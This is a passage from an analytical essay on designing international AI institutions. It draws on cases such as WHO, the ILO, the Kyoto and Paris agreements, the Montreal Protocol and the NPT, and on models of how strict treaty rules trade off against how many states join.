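Three bodies are still safer than one, because they would now fail 11% of the time, compared with 28% for a single body. But nearly all of that 11% comes from the shared cause, so a fourth or fifth body would hardly help.

The result is very different if the bodies do different jobs and all the jobs are necessary. Say one body writes the tests for AI models, another inspects data centres and a third settles disputes. Without the shared event, the chance that at least one of them fails is:

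1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

A single body doing all three jobs would fail only 20% of the time, but its failure would stop all three at once. Separate bodies would lose the same number of jobs on average, though they would tend to lose them one at a time, which helps only if the remaining jobs are still useful on their own.

Having several bodies is safer than having one only when they can replace each other, and many existing bodies can't. If the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants collapsed, the Basel Convention on hazardous waste could not ban those pollutants in its place. Three AI testing bodies could replace each other quite easily, but if they all relied on the same few companies for access to models, they could all lose that access at once.

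### The 2009 flu pandemic and claims of capture

In June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a new strain of H1N1 flu a pandemic. Some governments had vaccine purchase contracts that took effect once WHO declared a pandemic, so the decision was worth a lot of money to drug companies. The illness turned out to be milder than many officials had feared, and critics asked whether the companies had influenced WHO.

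Cihon and colleagues treat the episode as a case of undue corporate influence. The best evidence for this came from a 2010 investigation by the British Medical Journal and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. They found that some of the scientists who had helped write WHO's earlier guidance on flu drugs had taken money from the drugs' makers, and that WHO had not published these interests. Until the pandemic was over, WHO also kept secret the names of most of the experts who advised it on the declaration.

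In 2011, a committee of outside experts that had reviewed WHO's response reported no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's decisions. It criticised WHO for secrecy about its advisers, weak handling of conflicts of interest, and descriptions of pandemics that gave too little information about severity. The review was not fully independent, because WHO had convened the committee. But the critics had shown only that some advisers had conflicts of interest, not that those conflicts changed the decision, so the case is weaker evidence of capture than Cihon and colleagues suggest.

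An AI body would probably find it even harder to get independent advice, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. It could at least publish its advisers' names and interests from the start.

Splitting the work among many bodies may not reduce the risk of capture. A single body is cheaper to lobby, but Cihon and colleagues point out that powerful actors, unlike smaller ones, can send people to every forum. A large AI company could cover all ten forums in the earlier example, including the two where the ministry with four specialists had nobody to object.

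### How the International Labour Organization got stuck

The International Labour Organization (ILO) has written treaties on working conditions since 1919. Each member state sends four delegates, two from its government, one from employers and one from trade unions, and each delegate votes separately. By the 1990s this arrangement no longer suited many countries, because much of the developing world's workforce had informal jobs and no union. The ILO also had more than 170 treaties, some obsolete and many with few ratifications.

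Cihon and colleagues cite the ILO, which struggled to change who took part and how it made rules. Unions and employers held half the votes and had little reason to share their places with other groups. In 1997 the ILO's director-general proposed a label for countries that respected basic labour rights, but many developing countries opposed it because they feared that rich countries would use it against their exports.

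Old rules were also very hard to repeal. In 1997 ILO members adopted an amendment that would let them repeal obsolete conventions, but two-thirds of the membership had to ratify it, and it took effect only in 2015. A 1986 amendment to end the seats that ten leading industrial countries hold on the ILO's governing body was still short of ratifications almost 40 years later.

The ILO did adapt in ways that didn't require changing its constitution. In 1998 it adopted a declaration that all members must respect certain core rights, such as freedom from forced labour, even if they had not ratified the relevant conventions. A year later it adopted a convention against the worst forms of child labour, which every member had ratified by 2020. So the ILO could still produce useful rules, but it was extremely slow to change its own structure.

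Other bodies have changed direction much faster. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *What kills international organisations?*, describes how the Bank for International Settlements opened in 1930 mainly to handle Germany's reparation payments after the First World War. The payments ended two years later. But the bank's statute also tasked it with helping central banks cooperate, so it concentrated on that and still exists.

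In 1944 the conference that founded the International Monetary Fund called for the Bank for International Settlements to be liquidated, partly because it had helped Germany during the war. European central bankers lobbied to keep it, and the plan lapsed after the bank agreed to hand over looted gold.

The founders of an AI body could leave it similar room to change. If its treaty required it to test for dangerous abilities, its staff could update the tests as models improved. If the treaty listed the tests themselves, every update might need an amendment and years of ratifications, unless the treaty also had a review clause.

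### How often organisations die

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2018) tracked 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39%, no longer existed. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them had ended within their first two decades. Major organisations are less likely to disappear, but *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 that have done so since 1815.

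Cooperation doesn't always stop when an organisation ends. Of the 218 that ended, 61 had a formal successor and another 40 merged with or joined another body. Members dissolved 58, and 48 faded away, usually after ten years without visible activity. Four ended when their treaties expired, and the cause is unclear for the remaining few. Therefore, only about a fifth of the original 561 ended without another organisation formally taking over.

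This is some comfort to anyone who worries about a flagship AI institution failing. Cihon and colleagues think such a failure could discredit better proposals that came later, but they give no example. The League of Nations had 58 members at its peak and 23 when it dissolved in 1946, but governments had already founded the UN to replace it. However, the data can't include proposals that governments never made because an earlier failure had discouraged them. Security organisations also tended to close without a replacement, and an AI body caught up in military rivalry might be more like them than like a postal union.

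Organisations were more likely to survive if they had many members, had worldwide reach or did technical and scientific work. Each additional member was associated with about a 3% lower risk of ending at any given time. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted members at the end of an organisation's life, so part of this link may reflect members leaving bodies that were already failing.

The later study compared organisations in a period of upheaval and in a calmer one. It scored each organisation from 0 to 3 based on whether it had its own systems for settling disputes, monitoring members and enforcing rules.

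| | 1939–1949 | 1968–1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that died | 30% | 9% |
| Average age at the start: survivors, dead | 29 years, 22 years | 22 years, 9 years |
| Average members: survivors, dead | 23, 20 | 28, 8 |
| Average score for powers: survivors, dead | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.6 |

Young organisations were especially at risk in wartime, when 55% of those less than ten years old died. A large membership mattered less then than in the calmer period. The bodies that died in the 1940s had slightly more powers than the survivors, so the comparison gives little support to the claim in the study's abstract that a lack of central structures is a risk.

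A new AI body would be young and possibly created during a rivalry between great powers. A wide membership and mostly technical work might partly offset these disadvantages. The figures don't cover bodies that other organisations create, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites earlier research showing that such bodies ceased to exist at a significantly higher rate from 1981 to 1992.

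### Organisations that linger

An organisation can also survive without achieving much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) used data from 1948 to 2013 to study 70 economic organisations that aimed at free trade among their members. About 52% were alive, 38% were "zombies" and 10% were dead.

Gray first estimated how much each organisation's members would be expected to trade with each other, given things like the size of their economies and the distance between them. Gray classed an organisation as living if it was active and its members traded at least that much, as a zombie if it still had some activity but its members traded less, and as dead if it had no activity.

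This is a fairly rough test. War or bad roads may limit trade between members even if the organisation is good, and an organisation may be useful for something other than trade. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, did little to free up trade but became an important peacekeeping body. Some zombies also recover. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped convening meetings in 1994 and met in full again in 2012. In a 2026 policy brief, Gray uses four categories (life, stagnation, change, and decline or death) and compares an organisation's meetings and activities with those in its past.

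Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay vital if they could attract good staff and if their secretariats could carry out policy without close political control. A 2012 report found that the Caribbean Community's secretariat was struggling to fill senior posts. Its founders had put the secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was relatively prosperous, but Guyana later became much poorer and Georgetown more violent. An AI body could struggle to fill senior posts in any city, because it would be competing with AI companies for staff.

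### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on 20 January 2025, and the exit took effect a year later. The country had been WHO's largest donor, providing roughly a sixth of its income. By WHO's count, it left owing about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. In May 2025 WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the $5.3 billion originally proposed. They also agreed to pay 20% more in compulsory dues. Other donors were cutting aid as well, so the American exit explains only part of the reduction.

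A much longer list followed on 7 January 2026. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), a memorandum in the Federal Register, names 66 bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says they no longer serve American interests. A note from the American Society of International Law (ASIL) says the State Department called them redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or at odds with American policy.

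The legal effect of the US withdrawal is smaller than the list of 66 bodies suggests. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and that only a handful of them are on the list. Many of the other listed bodies are coalitions, funds or programmes, and some, such as the UN University, have no member states. For UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. It doesn't estimate how much money the listed bodies will lose.

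Some of the exits could still matter a great deal. They include withdrawals from the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so even a purely scientific body can lose an important member.

The United States is also due to leave UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, on 31 December 2026. It has left twice before and returned both times. UNESCO is less exposed than WHO to the loss of American money, which had fallen to about 8% of UNESCO's total budget by 2025.

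Organisations survive members' exits more often than these examples might suggest. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) used data on 532 organisations since 1909 in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* and found no general link between a member's withdrawal and the organisation's death. The risk rose when founding members left, but organisations were more likely to survive when economically powerful members left, perhaps because the exit prompted reforms or because the remaining members agreed more.

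These results don't clearly predict the effect of an American exit, since the United States is economically powerful and also helped found many of the bodies in question. The failure to find a general link also doesn't prove that withdrawals are harmless, because an organisation may stay open with fewer staff and less to do.

The same researchers counted 387 withdrawals from 1914 to 2022, or three to four a year, and about half of the states that left later returned. One exit doesn't usually lead to others, though the departure of a powerful state makes them more likely. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more countries had followed by 2017. Argentina announced that it would leave WHO about two weeks after the United States did.

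The remaining members may also find it easier to agree. WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think might not have been possible if the United States had taken part. But the members left one of the hardest issues, how to share samples of dangerous pathogens, for later talks.

The list of 66 is an example of a shared cause of failure. One government pulled back from dozens of bodies in a single memorandum, so spreading the work among them gave little protection against its departure. Canada similarly left several organisations after an austerity budget in the early 2010s.

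The United States did not leave the UN itself or the World Bank, where it has far more influence. Studies disagree on whether states are more likely to leave powerful organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no such pattern, but they cite another study that did. A state can also cripple a body without leaving it, as the blockade of the WTO's appeals court showed.

An AI body could protect itself against the loss of American money by spreading its dues widely. It could also raise its own income, which helped some organisations that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied get through hard times. A commission that managed shipping on the Danube charged tolls and borrowed against them when war in 1866 left it close to bankruptcy. An AI body might charge a fee for testing models, but it would then depend on the companies it was supposed to check. Even with enough money, it would still need American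 consent to inspect data centres in the United States.

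## Why strict rules keep states out

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a stricter rule may keep out some of the states that negotiators most want to bind. Suppose five states have limits of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on how strict a rule they will accept. The treaty sets one rule for all members, and a state joins only if the rule is within its limit. A rough measure of what the treaty achieves is the rule's strictness multiplied by the number of members.

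| Strictness of the rule | States that join | Total effect | Total effect if the most reluctant state counts as ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 28 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

If the states are equally important, the best rule is 6, even though two of the five stay out. The last column gives the most reluctant state ten times the weight of each of the others, which might be appropriate if it hosts most of the frontier AI companies. The best rule then falls to 2, because the other four can't make up for that state's absence. The best rule changes once that state's weight passes 5.

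The measure treats every step in strictness as equally useful, which may be wrong. If a safety test catches nothing below a strictness of 5, a rule set at 2 achieves nothing, even if every state adopts it.

### Separate limits for each state

If each state in the example accepts its own limit instead, all five join and the total is 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 = 30. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the trade-off between breadth and depth comes from assuming that all members must follow the same rule. Under that assumption, admitting a reluctant state weakens the rule for everyone. If members can take on different duties, the others don't have to do less when it joins.

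Gilligan illustrates this with five polluting states. Without a treaty, four of them emit 1 unit each and the fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four lowers the total to about 3.5. If the fifth state also joins, the total falls to about 2.2, although that state cuts its own emissions by only a third. The other four also cut more than before, because they now get something in return.

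Treaties often allow for differences between their members. GATT's founders did not turn states away for being too protectionist, and India was an early member despite having some of the world's highest trade barriers. The Kyoto Protocol gave industrialised countries different emission limits.

Separate limits also have drawbacks. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same agreement wastes incentives, since compliance is harder for some states than for others, but that tailoring the terms means negotiating many agreements. Reaching the total of 30 also requires negotiators to know each state's true limit, and a state that would accept 8 has a good reason to say it can manage only 4.

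Gilligan's model also leaves out the large problem of states that reject a treaty and still benefit from the others' efforts. In the model, if any invited state refuses the treaty, nobody gets one in that round. Gilligan calls this a limitation. In the pollution example, the fifth state would be slightly better off staying out while the other four cut their emissions.

### How many states stay in a treaty

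Economists say a state is free riding when it benefits from other states' efforts without contributing. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) worked out how many states would stay in a treaty if no outside power could force them to.

In a simple version of the model, each contributing state pays a cost *c*, and every state in the world gains *b* for each contributor. The cost is larger than *b*, so no state would contribute alone. If *k* members all contribute, each of them ends up with:

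*kb* − *c*

Members will contribute only if this gain is positive, and the stable group is the smallest one that makes it positive. For *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.5, the stable group has four states, and each gains 4 − 3.5 = 0.5.

If one of the four states left, the remaining three would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 by continuing to contribute, so they would stop. The state that left would then get 0 instead of 0.5, so it does better to stay.

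An outsider has no reason to join either. It already gets 4 from the four contributors without contributing itself. As a fifth member it would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, because the other four would contribute whether or not it joined.

The number of members doesn't depend on how many states exist. In a world of 190 states, each would gain 186.5 if they all contributed, but the treaty still keeps only four members. Those four produce about 2% of the gain that full cooperation would bring.

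A larger group can be stable if *c* is much higher than *b*, but then states gain little by cooperating. In one of Barrett's examples, *b* is 1, *c* is 149, and a treaty among all 150 states in the world can be stable. Each state gains only 1 from it. Barrett concludes that states find it hardest to cooperate when they would gain the most.

That conclusion is bleaker than the historical record. The model treats all states as identical and lets them contribute fully or not at all. *The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad, 2024) describes a standard version in which states choose how much to do and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. At most three states join in that version. Harstad notes that some real coalitions are much bigger, which has led economists to extend the model. One possible explanation is domestic politics, because a government may sign a treaty to bind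 its successors, even if other countries do little in return.

### Broad but shallow treaties

States can choose a level of effort between none and full. Barrett's *Consensus Treaties* considers a treaty that every state joins, with duties just modest enough to keep them all in. "Consensus" here means full membership, not the consensus rule for voting.

If all 190 states in the example make a tenth of the full effort, each loses 0.35 and gains 19, for a net gain of 18.65. Under the strict treaty, each of the four members had a net gain of 0.5 and each outsider 4, so every state prefers the weak treaty.

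A less demanding agreement is also easier to hold together. A state that leaves saves its contribution of 0.35 but loses the 0.1 that its own effort brought it, so it gains 0.25. The others can cancel that gain by reducing their combined effort by a little over 0.25. If everyone were making the full effort, a state that left would gain 2.5, and the others would have to threaten a cut ten times as large.

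Punishing free riders also hurts the states that do the punishing, so they may not carry out a threat to do it. Barrett (1999) therefore argues that free riding can persist even when every state has joined, because each does too little. Full membership may only mean that negotiators weakened the duties until no state objected to them.

Barrett gets this result by slightly relaxing the usual assumptions about which agreements rational states would stick to, and claims only that countries will "often" do better with a broad treaty. Finus and Maus similarly conclude in *Modesty may pay!* that modest targets can bring in more states and make a treaty more successful, though still short of the ideal.

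### What high compliance shows

Governments mostly comply with the treaties they join, and few treaties include serious penalties. In the early 1990s several scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that punishment was largely unnecessary. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, governments that lacked the means to comply, or unexpected social and economic changes. They recommended better ways to settle disputes, practical help and more transparency.

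Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states may comply with treaties because they choose ones that require little of them. As an analogy, they imagine a school board member who compares two districts' orchestras, one of which has cut its rehearsals by 75%. Both make few mistakes, so the board member decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

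Downs and colleagues argue that the punishment a treaty needs depends on its depth. In their model of a tariff agreement, threatening to retaliate for two periods is enough to support a 5% tariff cut. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and need longer retaliation. Even threatening to retaliate forever supports a cut of only about 37%.

The historical evidence is mixed, but most of it supports this argument. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, roughly froze the number of land-based missile launchers at what the two countries already had or were building. The second agreement let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, governments did make deeper commitments over time, but they also strengthened enforcement when they created the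 WTO.

The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are harder to reconcile with this argument. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles and later to cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30%, with no provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody knows what the country would have built without the treaties. That is fair, but it exposes a weakness in their argument, because judging a treaty's depth always depends on a guess about what states would have done without it, and a critic can usually make a different guess.

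The Chayeses also objected to punishment on practical grounds. Only major powers can impose sanctions on their own, and sanctions work best against weak countries, so other states tend to doubt that sanctions are legitimate. But Barrett points out that a threat that works never has to be carried out, so the rarity of sanctions doesn't prove they are useless.

Barrett thinks both sides neglected the question of who joins. Even if every state keeps its promises, few will join a demanding treaty. The worst a cheating member can do is behave as it would outside the treaty, so a threat strong enough to stop it leaving will also stop it cheating. On this view, the founders of an AI body should worry more about states staying out than about members cheating.

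### A test on environmental treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested which features of a treaty discourage states from joining. They counted how many states had ratified each of 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to all countries by 2006. They then compared the counts for treaties with and without each feature, allowing for the subject and for how long the treaty had been open.

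| Feature of the treaty | Ratifications compared with treaties without it |
|---|---|
| Specific quantitative targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | 6% more, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | 6% more, not statistically significant |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |
| Use of an existing secretariat | 16% fewer, not statistically significant |

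Precise targets seem to discourage states from joining a treaty, but monitoring and enforcement don't. Promises of financial or technical help were linked to many more ratifications. Bernauer and colleagues call this moderately good news, because negotiators may not have to weaken a treaty to attract members.

The encouraging result for monitoring and enforcement is less certain than it looks. The researchers could only record whether a treaty had such provisions, and they accept that most of these provisions may exist largely on paper, in which case they would give states little reason to stay out. The sample also leaves out the hardest problems, on which governments never agreed a treaty.

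The researchers had expected secretariats to attract members by offering advice and help, so the result surprised them. They suggest that treaties with their own secretariats may be more ambitious. If so, the figure doesn't show that founding a new body drives states away, but it doesn't support the hope that a new body will attract them either.

The study also counts every ratification equally, so losing the United States lowers a treaty's count by one, the same as losing Tuvalu. If a few states cause a problem, a treaty could do well on this measure and still fail because those states haven't joined.

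Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off appears when a large group negotiates its first trade agreement, because its members want different things. They expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements.

### Kyoto and Paris

The two main climate agreements made nearly opposite choices.

| | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
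|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Industrialised countries must meet binding emission limits | Every member must submit a national plan and take steps towards it |
| Who sets the targets | Negotiators, country by country | Each government for itself |
| If a state misses its target | It must make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period | No penalty |
| States with targets | 38 at signing | Nearly all |
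| United States | Signed, never ratified | Joined in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left again in January 2026 |

Kyoto's limits added up to a cut in emissions of about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. They varied widely between countries, so by Gilligan's logic the treaty should have been able to keep reluctant states in. But developing countries, including China, had no limits. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States without also binding developing countries. Separate limits may make a treaty less burdensome for each state but still fail to keep states that compare their burden with a rival's.

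The states that remained bound by their Kyoto targets met them, some by buying credits from abroad. This is a good example of what Downs and colleagues described, where states comply with a treaty because it requires little of them. Russia's and Ukraine's limits were far above their actual emissions, which had collapsed along with Soviet industry, and the 2008 financial crisis helped other countries meet their targets. Worldwide, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 50% higher in 2012 than in 1990.

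In *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, Barrett (2002) blamed Kyoto's problems on negotiators setting short-term targets first and only later worrying about whether states would join and comply. Barrett had warned earlier that the treaty might never enter into force, or might not last if it did. It did enter into force, but the second warning was nearly right. Canada left, and Japan and Russia took no new targets for the second period.

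The Paris climate negotiators put participation first. In the final hours, the American delegation insisted on changing one "shall" to "should", so that rich countries' economy-wide targets would not become a legal duty. Nearly every state joined the agreement. The United States has been a member for about nine years in total, whereas it never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

It's hard to say how much the Paris Agreement has achieved. Forecasts of warming under current policies have fallen since 2015, but cheaper solar power and batteries explain part of that, and global emissions were still rising ten years after the agreement. The American withdrawals also show that weak duties don't guarantee membership, since the United States had set its own target and faced no penalty for missing it.

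VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues that climate talks have confirmed Barrett's 1994 prediction that environmental agreements would be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow. Paris fits the first description, but Kyoto doesn't fit the second very well. Its limits covered few states and were not very demanding for many of them, so negotiators who accept a narrower agreement don't automatically get a deeper one.

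Some states that reject a treaty will still cooperate through other groups. Cihon and colleagues mention the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, a US-led group that won non-binding commitments from states without emissions limits under the Kyoto Protocol. Its supporters say it helped by getting around the deadlock in the UN talks. Its commitments were about as shallow as those critics complain of in the Paris Agreement.

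### Which states an AI rule needs

Two states matter far more than the rest for a limit on training frontier models. According to Brookings, the UN's scientific panel reported in July 2026 that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. A training limit that both countries accepted would cover about nine-tenths of that computing power, even if no other country joined. Without the United States, it would cover at most about a quarter.

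The American share is close to the ten out of fourteen held by the heavyweight state in the five-state example. In that example, the best uniform rule was whatever that state would accept.

Having few essential states is also an advantage. In Barrett's model, two states can always sustain cooperation if both prefer joint restraint to none. So the main obstacle to a training limit may be less free riding among 190 governments than whether the American and Chinese governments want joint restraint, and whether each could tell that the other was complying. This advantage may not last, since more states would have to join as computing power spread and training became cheaper.

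Multiplying strictness by membership can also be a poor measure of safety. Suppose the main danger is a single model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and that training it might take only a tenth of the world's computing power. Strict rules in most countries offer little protection if a company can train the model in a country with no rules. Setting a separate limit for each state doesn't solve this, because the danger depends on the laxest limit. Preventing such a model from being trained requires a common minimum standard, which brings back the trade-off that Gilligan's approach avoids.

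Rules on everyday uses of AI mostly benefit people in the country that adopts them, as when a government requires employers to test hiring software for bias or makes chatbots safer for children. Harstad calls this a local public good and shows that a country acting alone already has the right incentive when its policy has no effect abroad. In the environmental data, treaties on global goods attracted about 45% fewer ratifications than treaties on national goods, which fits the idea that states free ride more when the benefits are shared.

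A government can regulate hiring software without waiting for the United States or China, and foreign companies have to comply if they want to sell there. International agreement is still useful, mostly because it saves companies from meeting dozens of different standards. Countries can also choose different levels of strictness without putting each other in much danger, except where harm easily crosses borders, as with AI-assisted fraud and models that anyone can download.

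If a single rulebook covered both training and everyday uses, a state that objected to the training limits might reject all of it, including the rules on everyday uses that it would have accepted on their own.

### American and Chinese positions on binding rules

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

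The administration has also avoided binding rules at home. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, officials can designate certain frontier models through a classified process, and developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Brookings notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval. It would be odd for the United States to refuse to impose a duty on its own companies but accept it from an international body.

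The United States does sign broad agreements when they require little. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

China is officially more favourable to an international institution, and its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions within the UN on creating one. But the initiative also says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, which would be hard to reconcile with a limit that preserved an American lead. China's own World AI Cooperation Organization sets no limits.

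China would probably concede least on inspection. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to its training processes or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also argues that the United States has no incentive to restrict its industry through international agreements, since it could regulate that industry itself.

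The argument about the United States seems too strong, because an international agreement might restrain Chinese companies, which American regulation can't do. An American government that feared what those companies could build might accept a limit on its own industry in exchange. But it would want to verify that China was complying, which would again require inspection.

For now, the strictest rule both governments would accept is probably quite weak. Both could take part in scientific assessment, and perhaps report serious incidents, without letting anyone into a data centre, though neither signed even the September 2026 call.

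Chatham House expects serious cooperation only after a crisis, if at all. But what governments will accept can change a lot. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspection of its nuclear forces for decades, then accepted it in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

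## What persuades reluctant states to accept strict rules

Negotiators can change how strict a rule a state will accept. In the free-riding example, each contributing state paid 3.5 and got 1 back from its own effort, so a state that expected the others to carry on was 2.5 better off outside the treaty. A reward for joining, or a penalty for staying out, would reverse that decision if it were worth more than 2.5. Treaties use five main tools to persuade states:

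| Tool | Whose incentive it changes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits for members only | States that want the benefit | Outsiders can get it elsewhere |
| Payments | States that would lose money by complying | Donors stop paying, or recipients hold out for more |
| Trade penalties | Outsiders that sell to members or buy from them | The outsider trades little with members, or is big enough to retaliate |
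| Minimum-participation clause | States whose refusal would stop the treaty | A required state doesn't want the treaty, or expects the others to go ahead anyway |
| Verification | States that would comply if they knew their rivals did | Cheating is easy to hide, or nobody responds to it |

A minimum-participation clause sets how many states, or which ones, must join before a treaty binds anyone. Suppose the treaty in the example needs ten members. Once nine have joined, the tenth chooses between a working treaty, worth 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 to it, and no treaty, worth nothing. It should join, but an eleventh state would not have the same reason to join, because the treaty would already be in force.

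In theory, a clause requiring all 190 states to join before a treaty takes effect would bring everyone in. But if one state refused, the other 189 could each gain 185.5 by going ahead without the clause, so the threat to abandon the treaty isn't very believable. The clause can also give a veto to states that dislike the treaty. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states. It has never entered into force because nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification.

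Payments can cause quarrels over who gets what. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus describes three regions that gain 300 by cooperating and take 100 each. Any two of them can agree on a new split, such as 110 each, which leaves 80 for the third. The third could then offer one of them a better deal, and so on. Nordhaus therefore leaves payments out of his proposal, though he would exempt very poor countries from its duties.

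### The Montreal Protocol's trade limits and fund

By 2009 every state had ratified the Montreal Protocol, according to the WTO. The protocol used most of these tools at once. Its minimum-participation clause required at least 11 members that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members in 1990. Later they also stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains an accounting rule that added to the pressure. The treaty defined a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100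 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-member would be counted as consuming 100 tonnes instead of 70, so it had a reason to persuade its customers to join.

The trade limits were also meant to stop factories from undercutting the treaty by moving to countries outside it, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Non-members were exempt if they followed the rules and supplied data to prove it, so the limits penalised states for using the chemicals freely rather than for staying outside the treaty. SPREP, a Pacific environmental organisation, says in its *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) that such exceptions are common in environmental treaties.

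The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, but China and India still wanted help with the cost. In 1990 members agreed to set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The tools' effect on the countries that made most of the chemicals is harder to judge. An American government study estimated that the cuts would be well worth their cost to the United States even if it acted alone. The cost also turned out to be lower than industry had predicted. American companies sold more than $500 million of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, each year and argued that they had no viable alternatives. But in October 1986, almost a year before governments agreed the protocol, DuPont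 announced that substitutes could be on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives.

DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, argues that American companies came to prefer an international rule because they expected strict regulation at home and didn't want foreign competitors to escape it. Some of the main CFC producers also developed the substitutes, so a worldwide phase-out would create customers for their new products. DeSombre calls the treaty's success remarkable but particular to ozone, because the chemicals had fairly specific uses and industry's interests were relatively easy to align with a ban.

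Cheap substitutes and self-interest probably explain why the big producers joined, while the fund better explains why China and India did. The trade limits may have mattered most for industrialising exporters such as South Korea, which joined in 1992. But these incentives all operated at about the same time, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

Large developing countries had largely phased out CFCs by the 2010 deadline, although DeSombre had worried that they might take the money and later refuse to give up the chemicals.

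AI safety rules could appeal to companies for similar reasons. A developer that already has to pass strict tests at home would gain if its foreign rivals had to pass them too. A limit on training lacks this appeal, because the developer has no substitute to sell in place of a more capable model.

### Civilian nuclear technology in return for inspection

The IAEA grew out of a speech President Eisenhower gave at the UN in December 1953. The United States had tried to keep its nuclear technology secret after the Second World War, but the Soviet Union and Britain had built bombs anyway. Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian technology through an international agency.

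At first the IAEA inspected only particular materials and facilities, often because the country that supplied them insisted. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and must let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes very unequal duties. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had all tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, and the treaty lets them keep their arsenals. They have to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but they open only selected civilian sites to IAEA inspectors, and do so voluntarily. India called this discriminatory and never joined, and neither did Pakistan or Israel.

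Nearly every state without nuclear weapons joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered them civilian nuclear technology if they agreed not to build a bomb. The technology was only one reason to join. West Germany and Japan had American military protection, and many countries mainly wanted assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build a bomb. Sharing the technology also carried a risk, since India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 2008 the main exporting countries agreed to allow sales of civilian nuclear technology to India, which was still outside the treaty, and this made the benefit less exclusive to members.

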